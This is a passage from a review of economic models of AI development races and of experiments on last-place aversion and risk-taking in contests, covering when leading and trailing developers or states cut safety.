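The table applies this formula to the earlier example of public information, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead in capability of 0.2.

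| Decisiveness | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader wins | Disaster risk | Part of the risk that comes from the laggard winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65% | 0% | None |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 62% | 28% | 13 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% | 15 percentage points |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% | None |

When luck matters a great deal, neither team cuts safety, because doing so gains too little. At a decisiveness of 6, both teams cut safety, the leader somewhat less than the laggard. The leader still accounts for slightly more than half of the disaster risk, and the laggard for the rest. So the finding that laggards never cause the disaster depends on the assumption that they never win.

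Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is usually less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier above that.

Information about rivals can reveal a wide gap, which lets both teams be careful, or a narrow one, which leads both to cut safety. Luck makes the cuts smaller when the gap is narrow. If the teams are tied and the better score is certain to win, each cuts its safety to zero. With a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9, tied teams each keep a safety level of about 0.37. Under private information, a weak team can't tell whether its rival is slightly or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks, and with luck involved it sometimes wins.

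Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore disagree with Armstrong and colleagues mostly about how surely a small advantage decides the race, and partly about the values of enmity and µ. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to. At the values in Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a disaster risk of about 49% whether information is public or private, and neither paper finds that teams become safer by learning only their own capability.

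Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a technology requires a search through many possible ideas, and high when it improves on an existing one. By that reasoning, publishing capabilities would do more good early in a technology's development than late. If AI progress comes mainly from spending more on known methods, the AI race may already be quite decisive, but nobody has measured its decisiveness.

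Real developers also have only partial information about their rivals. They can test a rival's released models but not its unreleased ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), such hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this effect can't appear when each team decides only once, because a team never gets to respond to what it sees.

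### Historical illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet government exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had been ahead while believing it was behind, much like the weak winner under private information.

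They contrast this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and countries such as Argentina and Brazil chose not to race. The contrast fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The missile case shows a country building faster, but does not show that it measurably reduced its precautions, and states had many other reasons to join the treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose only one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information type (private or public).

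### When the loser's safety matters too

In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-player model, makes the same assumption. But a developer that loses the race may still run dangerous tests or release a harmful system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels.

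The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, for two reasons. The loser tends to be the less careful team, and its carelessness now affects the outcome. Each team also bears less of the consequences of its own safety cuts, so it cuts more. If the winner and the loser count equally, the enmity is 0.9, and no team knows its capability, safety falls by up to 45%.

Sharing the responsibility can also change which team cuts safety most. A weak team that doesn't greatly mind losing now has a reason to be careful, since its own precautions make its rival's victory safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, under private information and with enmity below its maximum, teams of moderately high capability replace the weakest teams as the most careless, and they are also more likely to win than the weakest.

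## AI race models that unfold over time

Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, real developers can also wait. A state that doesn't yet understand a new weapon can study it for another year, and a company that is behind today may catch up in that time. A laggard can wait instead of gambling, but the leader may use the time to pull further ahead.

### Waiting, deploying and cutting corners

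In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to be the first to use a technology successfully. It is a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and its authors call the full draft preliminary.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, the two states see each other's levels and then simultaneously choose whether to wait or to deploy any version of the technology up to their own level. A state at level 2 can deploy its strongest version or a weaker one that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. If the states deploy versions of different strength, the stronger one takes effect first, and the weaker one matters only if the race is still open. If the versions are equally strong, the order is random.

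When a period ends without a winner or a disaster, the race continues, and each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can win without risk. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

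Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, that knowledge grows too slowly to matter, and that a single attempt at deployment has these chances:

| Attempt | Wins the race | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, strongest version | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Leader, weaker version | 29% | 1% | 70% |
| Leader, strongest version | 40% | 10% | 50% |

If the laggard stays out, the leader can keep trying its weaker version until the race ends, and the risk of disaster is 3.3%. The laggard almost always loses, and with an enmity of 0.4 its payoff is −0.42. If the laggard deploys its own version in every period, it wins a third of the time. This raises the risk of disaster to 18%, but the laggard still chooses to deploy because its payoff improves to −0.38.

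The leader now also has a reason to take more risk. Its payoff is −0.32 if it keeps its weaker version and −0.29 if it switches to its strongest, because it then always goes first and often wins before the laggard can cause a disaster. The switch raises the total risk to 23%. Both states are worse off than when the laggard stayed out, but neither can now improve its payoff by changing only its own choice.

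If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the same weaker version as the leader. It no longer needs to take a 10% risk of disaster for a reasonable chance of winning, and the total risk falls back to 3.3%.

A less hostile laggard would have stayed out from the start. At an enmity of 0.2, staying out is worth −0.23 and gambling −0.28. A much weaker laggard would also stay out. If it won only 2% of its attempts with level-1 technology, with the same 10% risk of disaster, it would gamble only at an enmity above about 0.8.

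These examples follow the general findings of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader's capability, the laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If a laggard that was waiting catches up, the shared risk rises, provided knowledge grows at a noticeable rate. Two states are then deploying imperfect versions instead of one, so a disaster is more likely before either masters the technology.

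In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety only to stay ahead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the leader also takes risks to end the race before the laggard's risk-taking causes a disaster. The leader loses this second motive in a version of their model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Both states still take risks to avoid losing, and Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold.

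Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one of their numerical examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states deploy their strongest version at every stage if it causes a disaster in less than about 17% of attempts. Between 17% and 20%, an equilibrium exists in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and the states use only the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the disaster rate from, say, 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they may already be using their most dangerous version.

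Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so their results describe races in which the states coordinate well. The basic model also has too few knowledge levels to compare a small gap with a large one. In an extension where even level 3 is risky, a large gap is safest if enmity is low or the laggard's technology seldom works, but most dangerous if enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well. In this model, being far behind deters a laggard only if it also means little chance of winning.

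### Trading knowledge for restraint

If a laggard is dangerous, the leader might pay it to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why this may not work. A laggard who accepts a single large payment can spend it and keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, the laggard falls further behind while it stays out, until it can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start.

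Their companion working paper, also preliminary, studies a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to the leader to threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

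Whether such a deal is possible depends on the gap and on what the states are competing for. When ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When ordinary advances are valuable and the stakes of being first to a transformative AI are also high, the states avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* combines these results and concludes that when technological preeminence is very rewarding, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind cannot pressure the leader to share, while one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to agree to stop.

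Stafford and Trager find that these deals can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to pursue them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help is part of the reason so few have, alongside the protection that nuclear-armed allies offered.

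The model doesn't include spending on safety. It predicts when a laggard will accept a deal to leave a race, which would reduce the pressure on both sides to cut corners. It doesn't predict how careful a laggard who refused the deal would be.

### When a leader will wait for its rival

Unlike states, companies in these models earn money throughout the race, not only at the end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold.

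Two patterns can be equilibria. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower still races, but the leader may stop and wait for the safety threshold or its rival to catch up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance together no faster than the threshold does.

Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's rises. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The hazard from racing is an average rate of disaster that accounts for how the danger builds up. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more to both firms, and pacing can't last. If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down, without slowing its rival. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile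 even against such a rival, and both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, the firms may both pace or both race.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that rises at half of full speed, the two figures are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a hazard of 0.9, where the leader is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will race forever, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival draws level, so it races. If the rival will start pacing once it has caught up, the leader does better to slow down. With the same lead and the same hazard, the leader may therefore race or slow down, depending on what it expects its rival to do.

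The follower in this model always races, but it adds no danger while it is behind, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates risk. Its speed therefore doesn't show that it is cutting safety in any harmful sense. The assumption that only the leader creates risk suits dangers that come only from the most capable system, but it fits poorly when a careless laggard could also cause harm. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for example, a state with weaker technology can cause the disaster itself.

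Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in their model, a leader who would race with a given lead would also race with any larger one. If the leader waited, a larger lead would take longer to shrink before the follower drew level and began to pace. But when the hazard is above the higher figure, a leader at the threshold slows down however large its lead is. A leader already far above the threshold may race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

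Secrecy also changes the result, because a firm whose progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model can race and build up a lead before its rival responds. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and progress stays hidden for six months, that lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. The firms can keep pacing whatever the delay if the hazard is high enough, but if it is moderate, they can do so only when the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

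In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start out equal, and a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm learns immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If the firms are slow to learn this, each would prefer to stop second, and if they are very slow, neither may ever stop. Because the firms start out equal, the model provides little information about a firm that is behind from the start.

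### When the number of rivals matters more than position

Much recent economic research on AI competition focuses on how many firms are racing rather than which one is ahead. The main results from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, concern the number of firms and the resources each one has. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources lower the risk because each firm can use them to improve safety as well as speed. Beyond the critical number, where firms expect AGI to leave them worse off, extra resources raise the risk.

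Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026) that the firms keep racing beyond that number because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. The same reasoning could apply to a laggard, but it doesn't depend on being behind. A firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar problem. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the labs race, but would take 69 months if a common rule set the share that was best for all three labs together.

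In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race and 4.1% under the common rule. If every lab instead had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but remained free to race, the probability would fall only to 53.6%.

The labs race in this model for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan finds that removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the difference depends on the order of removal, however, and averages 65% over both orders. That average falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

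These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model is therefore not independent evidence that labs would race that fast. If the race lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make labs behave as assumed.

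In Gan's model, the labs are alike and choose a constant research share, so none responds to falling behind, but the possibility of getting ahead still matters a great deal. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could gain a lead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Stafford and colleagues are more cautious about openness. In their model, it can make a reckless laggard safer by bringing it level with the leader, but it can also make a laggard that was too weak to gamble strong enough to do so.

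Evolutionary models give little direct evidence about how being ahead or behind affects risk-taking. In a model by Han and colleagues (2020), a process like natural selection can remove unsafe developers over time. Stafford and Trager point out that this approach leaves out strategic choice. They also object that deploying new technology always carries some risk and that one developer's failure can harm the others. Such a model may help explain which habits spread through an industry, but it omits a laggard's choice to gamble because it sees that it is behind.

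### Narrow, moderate and wide gaps

The models measure the gap in different units. In the comparison below, a gap is narrow if the competitors are level or nearly level, moderate if the laggard could still win by taking a large risk, and wide if even a large risk would give it little chance of winning.

| Model | Narrow gap | Moderate gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Leader cuts safety most | Leader keeps more safety | Leader can keep full safety |
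| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, high enmity | Both prefer the weaker, better understood version | Laggard cuts corners, and the leader may follow | Laggard waits |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed*, moderate enmity | Both deploy, with some risk | Laggard waits | Laggard waits |
| *The IAEA Solution*, high rewards for being first | Race | Deal possible | Race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, moderate hazard | Leader may wait, if it expects its rival to pace | Leader is no more willing to wait | Leader is no more willing to wait, and may race |

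The models disagree most about narrow gaps. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, nearly equal teams are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a tie safer, because a state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of winning with a version of the technology it understands, and may master the technology if it waits. Which prediction fits AI better depends on whether a developer can remain competitive for another few months without skipping its tests, since a tie is safer only if it can.

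The idea that laggards are reckless has the strongest support when the gap is moderate, but only if enmity is high. The laggard must consider losing nearly as bad as a disaster, or have technology that often wins and seldom causes a disaster. A leader may also find it easiest to strike a deal with a laggard who is moderately behind, because a competitor who could plausibly win by gambling can bargain by offering not to gamble.

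When the gap is wide, most of the models predict a harmless laggard, but their predictions about the leader differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its advantage to be careful, because it gains nothing from going faster than it needs to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more with every advance, so a large lead may give it more profit to protect by racing on.

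The number of months a developer is behind is therefore a poor guide to how much safety it will give up. Being six months behind might leave one developer with no realistic chance of winning, while another could still win by skipping tests on its system. The second developer is more dangerous, particularly if it would find its rival's victory intolerable.

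## Experiments on last-place aversion

The competitors in these models care about their position only for what it will bring them later. Real people may also feel last-place aversion, a special dislike of being at the bottom. If the people who run a trailing AI company felt it, they might gamble even when the prize gave them no reason to.

The best-known evidence comes from *Last-Place Aversion* by Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013). No prize in their gambling experiment depended on rank, so rank-based prizes can't explain the players' choices.

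### The gambling experiment

Kuziemko and colleagues recruited 84 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory and divided them into 14 groups of six, which stayed together for nine rounds. At the start of each round, a computer randomly gave the six players different balances, from $1.75 for last place to $3.00 for first place, in steps of 25 cents. Everyone could see all the balances and ranks. Each player then chose between a sure payment of $0.13 and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $0.50 and a 25% chance of losing $1.00.

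The lottery is worth 0.75 × $0.50 − 0.25 × $1.00 = $0.125 on average, half a cent less than the sure payment. After everyone had chosen, the players saw the new balances and ranks, and the computer shuffled the original six balances for the next round. At the end, the experimenters picked one player from the session at random and paid that player's balance from one random round.

They also tried not to make players concerned about status. Players sat in separate booths, made up their own screen names and knew that their ranks were random. The screen described the bottom player as in sixth place, never last place.

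The table shows what could happen to a player in each position if the other five all took the sure payment.

| Starting place | Starting balance | After the sure payment | After winning the lottery | After losing the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.00 | $3.13, first | $3.50, first | $2.00, fifth |
| Second | $2.75 | $2.88, second | $3.25, first | $1.75, last |
| Third | $2.50 | $2.63, third | $3.00, second | $1.50, last |
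| Fourth | $2.25 | $2.38, fourth | $2.75, third | $1.25, last |
| Fifth | $2.00 | $2.13, fifth | $2.50, fourth | $1.00, last |
| Last | $1.75 | $1.88, last | $2.25, fifth | $0.75, last |

A win moves anyone below first place up one place. A loss drops players in second to fifth place to last, and the leader to fifth. Gambling therefore lowers the last-place player's chance of finishing last from 100% to 25%, but raises that chance from zero to 25% for players in second to fifth place. Someone who especially dislikes last place has a reason to gamble when already there and a reason to play safe when just above it.

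The calculation is harder if players expect one another to gamble. In Kuziemko and colleagues' equilibrium, the fifth-place player sometimes gambles too, because the player below may win their gamble and overtake them. But people in laboratory games often don't reason that far. If players ignored the others' choices, or assumed the others chose at random, last-place aversion would give only the last-place player a reason to gamble.

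Over the 756 choices, players took the lottery 59.1% of the time. Kuziemko and colleagues estimate that players in last place took it 13.5 percentage points more often than the others, which implies a rate of about 70% in last place and an average of about 57% elsewhere. The rate hardly varied from first through fifth place, so players didn't gamble more in fifth place to defend their position or in second place to reach the top.

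Being last therefore changed the decision of roughly one player in seven. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with an effect from about 3 to 24 percentage points.

### Other explanations for the result

Ordinary attitudes to risk don't easily explain the pattern. The computer assigned the ranks at random, so the players in last place weren't simply people who liked gambling. The result barely changed when each person's choices were compared with their own choices at other ranks. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people take more risk when they have more money, so the last-place player should have gambled least.

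Another possible explanation is a general dislike of inequality. In a standard model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, having more. Kuziemko and colleagues calculated how gambling would change each kind of inequality for each player and controlled for both in their estimate. They tested several other explanations in the same way.

| Explanation allowed for | Extra gambling in last place (percentage points) | Standard error |
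|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Being in the bottom half | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Being lower than in the previous round | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| How many places the gamble gains or loses on average | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Dislike of inequality | 17.9 | 9.1 |
| A steady effect of rank, from first to last | 10.4 | 6.4 |

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The estimates in the first three rows are significant at that level, and the others aren't. The rows for being in the bottom half and being lower than before test ideas from prospect theory, using the middle of the group and the player's previous rank as the respective reference points. Neither accounts for much of the effect.

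The last row shows the main weakness. If people gamble slightly more with each place they fall, the last-place player will gamble most even without any special dislike of last place. The estimated slope is small, about 5 points from first place to last, but with only six ranks it is hard to tell a steady slope from a jump at the bottom.

The gamble's effect on rank also differs by position. In the table of outcomes above, gambling moves the last-place player up 0.75 places on average and the fifth-place player up 0.5, but moves the second-place player down 0.25. If players simply enjoyed climbing, they should have gambled steadily less the higher they ranked. Instead, gambling dropped between last and fifth place and then stayed about level.

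### When positions last

Players in this experiment get a new balance each round, so losing a gamble doesn't set them back in later rounds as it would a company. Kuziemko and colleagues therefore ran another version, with 12 groups of six, in which balances carried over between rounds. The sure payment was half the gap between the last two players, and a win was worth the gap between last and fourth place.

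The last-place player again gambled more than players nearer the top, but so did the fifth-place player. The fifth-place player gambled slightly more often than the last-place player, though this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the risk of a negative balance. In some rounds, the last-place player couldn't catch the next player even by winning the gamble, as long as that player took the sure payment. In those rounds, players near the bottom were no more willing to gamble than the others.

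Players in fifth place may gamble because they dislike being near the bottom as well as at it, or because they expect the player below to gamble and could be overtaken if they don't. Kuziemko and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since players in this version were much more likely to face the same neighbour from one round to the next. If they are right, a competitor just above the bottom in a real race might also take risks because of what it expects the one below to do.

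### Transfers, wages and replications

The rest of the evidence from Kuziemko and colleagues concerns redistribution, not risk. In one experiment, six players received balances from $1 to $6, and each had to give an extra $2 to one of two other players, usually the person directly above or below. Giving it to the person below meant being overtaken. Players chose the poorer person 75% of the time overall, but less than 60% of the time when they were second to last. An eight-player version produced a similar pattern. In a survey of 489 American workers, nearly 80% wanted a higher minimum wage, but support was weaker among those who earned up to a dollar more than the minimum. An increase might have left them tied for the lowest wage.

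Later attempts to repeat the transfer experiment have had mixed results. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated one finding from each of 18 articles, with enough participants for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. One of the experiments they repeated was the six-player transfer game from the work on last-place aversion. FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

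Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also found no last-place aversion when they repeated the original design. When they changed it so that players kept the same rank in every round, players found last place distinctly worse than any higher place. Players at most ranks also disliked rank reversals, in which two people swap places. Perhaps people don't care about a rank that lasts only one round. If so, the fixed-rank design is the better guide to a race, where a competitor may stay behind for years.

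The gambling task appears never to have been directly replicated, so the claim that people in last place take more risk depends on the 84 players in the main experiment and 72 in the version with lasting balances. The replication record in experimental economics gives some reason for caution. Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 findings, and seven didn't reach significance in the original direction. These seven included only one of the eight studies whose original result would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time if there were no real effect, but six of the ten with weaker original evidence. Kuziemko and colleagues report their main gambling result as significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which places it in the weaker group.

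Martinangeli and Windsteiger studied changes in the distribution of income, not gambling, but a dislike of being overtaken could also explain the gambling result. Anyone in first to fifth place drops at least one place if the lottery goes badly, while the last-place player can't drop any further. Someone who disliked being overtaken at any rank would therefore be most willing to gamble in last place and about equally reluctant everywhere else, which is roughly how the players behaved. Allowing for the average number of places gained or lost doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because people may mind losing any place, regardless of how many they lose.

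The leader's behaviour could in principle distinguish between the two explanations. If the others play safe, the leader can be overtaken but can't fall to last place, so last-place aversion predicts that the leader will gamble slightly more than the players in second to fifth place. But if players respond in proportion to the change in their chance of being last, the difference would be only about 3 percentage points, which is too small for this experiment to detect.

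The distinction matters in races with several competitors. A dislike of last place would have little effect on a leader with four rivals behind it, but a dislike of being overtaken would make that leader cautious about gambles. However, it might also make the leader hurry if a rival were closing in.

### What people do near the top

A low rank can also make people work harder without making them take more risk. In *First-Place Loving and Last-Place Loathing* (Gill, Kissová and colleagues, 2015), participants did a task that required real effort and then learned their rank. Chance decided who ranked higher among those who had worked equally hard, so later differences in their effort could be attributed to rank. Participants increased their effort most after being ranked first or last, and responded least to a rank in the middle. Their pay didn't depend on performance, so they weren't working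 harder for money.

The experiment by Gill and colleagues measured effort and gave participants no risky option. It is evidence that being last can make people work harder, but it can't show whether they would gamble or cut corners. Participants ranked first also worked harder, so the results don't support the idea that leaders relax.

A survey provides more relevant evidence about a competitor in second place. Shechter and Hardisty (2020), in *Preferences for rank in competition*, asked more than 3,000 people to imagine an anonymous contest with six or ten competitors and no prizes, such as taking the most steps in a month. Participants chose between a guaranteed place and a gamble that would put them either first or last. The researchers varied the odds until the participant found the two options about equally good.

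The odds give each place a value on a scale from 0 for last to 1 for first. Suppose someone in a contest of six considers a guaranteed second place as good as a 70% chance of first and a 30% chance of last, so second place is worth 0.70. If third place is worth 0.55, an even chance of first or third is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.775, so this person would rather take that gamble than stay second. If fourth place is worth 0.35 and fifth 0.20, an even chance of fourth or last is worth only 0.175, so the same person would rather stay fifth.

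In general, participants were willing to take risks to move from second to first but avoided risks that could move them from second-to-last to last. They also cared more about falling from first to second than from second-to-last to last. Shechter and Hardisty conclude that people seek first place and avoid last place, and that the desire for first is stronger.

This conflicts with the gambling experiment, in which players in second place showed no special desire to reach first. Shechter and Hardisty suggest that randomly assigned balances don't make people feel the rivalry they feel in a contest won by effort. That is plausible, but their participants only imagined being in second place and lost nothing if a gamble failed. People may take more risks in a questionnaire than they would with months of work at stake.

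### Whether second place resembles last place

In a race between two states or two companies, the competitor in second place is also in last place. It may dislike being last, being behind or being beaten by this particular rival, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone. In a race with five serious competitors, second place is closer to the top than to the bottom, so the second-place players whom Kuziemko and colleagues observed are a better comparison. Those players gambled no more than players in the middle.

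It isn't always obvious who is last, however. Kuziemko and colleagues note that almost nobody is last in the national income distribution, and that people may compare themselves with a smaller group that depends on the question. The managers of an AI company that ranks third in the world, ahead of hundreds of others, could still feel last if they consider only the top two developers their real rivals.

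Even for a company that does see itself as last, the gambling experiment supports only a modest prediction. The two options were worth almost the same on average, so last-place players gave up almost nothing by gambling. The result doesn't show that they would accept a clearly worse gamble to escape last place, as a hockey team does when it pulls its goalie. The players also couldn't leave the game, while real competitors who fall behind often can.

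The experiment could overstate or understate how much rank matters when the stakes are high. People may care about rank when less than a dollar is involved but think mainly about money when a bad decision could ruin them. On the other hand, Kuziemko and colleagues expected random ranks and anonymity to weaken last-place aversion, because nobody could take a low rank as a judgement of their ability. Managers whose company has publicly fallen behind could take it that way, so they may respond more like the finance professionals mentioned earlier, who took more risk when they trailed in a ranking without prizes.

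Organisations also make decisions differently from individual participants in an experiment. A chief executive who hates being last may need the agreement of a board, investors and engineers, some of whom have more to lose from a failed gamble than from a low rank. None of these experiments tested groups that had to agree on whether to take a risk.

The experiments also didn't include a safety margin. A player who lost the lottery lost only their own money, and the loss could even move other players up the ranking, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would endanger others to escape last place.

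## Experiments on contests, including an idealised AI race

Players in the experiments on last-place aversion won nothing for finishing first. When a contest has a prize for winning, experimenters can calculate which choice gives a player the best chance of it and check whether people make that choice.

### Contests in which luck is shared

*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) analyses a contest in which two players simultaneously choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and one of them may already have a lead. The model allows any degree of correlation between the players' risky outcomes, from 0, where one player's outcome doesn't help predict the other's, to 1, where both gambles turn out the same.

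For example, suppose the leader is 10 points ahead, and gambling leaves a player's average score unchanged but adds a standard deviation of 10. If neither player gambles, the leader is certain to win. If only the laggard gambles, it wins about 16% of the time. If both gamble and their luck is independent, the laggard's chance rises to 24%, so the leader should play safe. But if their luck has a correlation of 0.8, their results mostly move together and the laggard's chance falls to about 6%, so the leader should gamble too.

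In this example, the standard deviation of the gap is σ when one player gambles and σ√(2(1 − ρ)) when both do, where ρ is the correlation between the two gambles. So the leader does better to copy the laggard's gamble when ρ is above one half. The laggard then wants to do the opposite of what the leader does, as in Cabral's model of two research paths.

Nieken and Sliwka conclude that risk-taking depends crucially on the size of the lead and on how correlated the competitors' luck is, and they report that participants in their experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted. AI developers that use similar methods may have highly correlated luck, so a leader among them could have the same reason to copy a rival.

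### Gambling for a single prize

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put 120 students at a Norwegian university into groups of three. In each of nine rounds, each student received 100 units and chose how many to invest in a lottery, with a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times the amount invested and a two-thirds chance of losing it. The student in each group with the most units after nine rounds won 600 Norwegian kroner, about $108 at the time, and the other two received only a small participation fee.

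Half of the students chose a new investment every round and saw how their rivals had done. The others fixed their investment for three rounds at a time and saw the results only after each block. The table gives the average investment out of 100.

| Choices and feedback | Rounds | Leaders | Laggards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | Whole contest | 47.2 | 68.2 |
| Every three rounds | 4–6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
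| Every three rounds | 7–9 | 54.8 | 77.2 |

With feedback every round, laggards invested far more than leaders, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With feedback in blocks, the same pattern appeared only at the end. Leaders invested more than laggards in rounds 4–6, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The theory predicts the direction of these results better than their size. When players choose every round, Eriksen and Kvaløy show that a leader never improves its chances by investing more than the laggards. When players choose in blocks and think only about the current block, laggards should invest everything, and so should the leader unless its lead is large enough to survive a loss. In the experiment, however, laggards in the middle block invested less than half their units.

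Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people may dislike trailing while the contest is still running. Someone who fixes a high stake for three rounds could end up far behind, so this dislike would make people more cautious early on. Near the end, only winning matters, so the caution should disappear. If this is right, a dislike of being behind can reduce gambling among people who aren't yet desperate, which complicates the usual view that people who are behind take more risks.

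Some of the difference between leaders and laggards in this contest also reflects how cautious they already were, because cautious players are more likely to take the lead. If two players invest everything and the third invests nothing, the third leads after the first round 44% of the time, because the other two often both lose. Eriksen and Kvaløy reduce this problem by controlling for each player's previous investment and gender. They still estimate that leaders in the version with feedback every round wanted to invest about 41 units less. The size of the deficit had a much smaller effect, with another 100 units behind adding only 3.5 units to a player's investment.

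The lottery also had a positive average return of about one unit for every six invested. Laggards could gamble without lowering their average score, while leaders gave up some of theirs for safety. A hockey team that pulls its goalie makes a much worse bet. The result shows that laggards take risks with a positive average return more readily than leaders do, but not how much average score they would give up for a long shot at winning.

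Another group of students faced the same lottery with feedback every round, but kept their own earnings and had no rivals. They invested 49.2 units on average, close to the leaders' 47.2. This suggests that the contest mainly changed the behaviour of laggards, although the groups also differed in how much money they could win.

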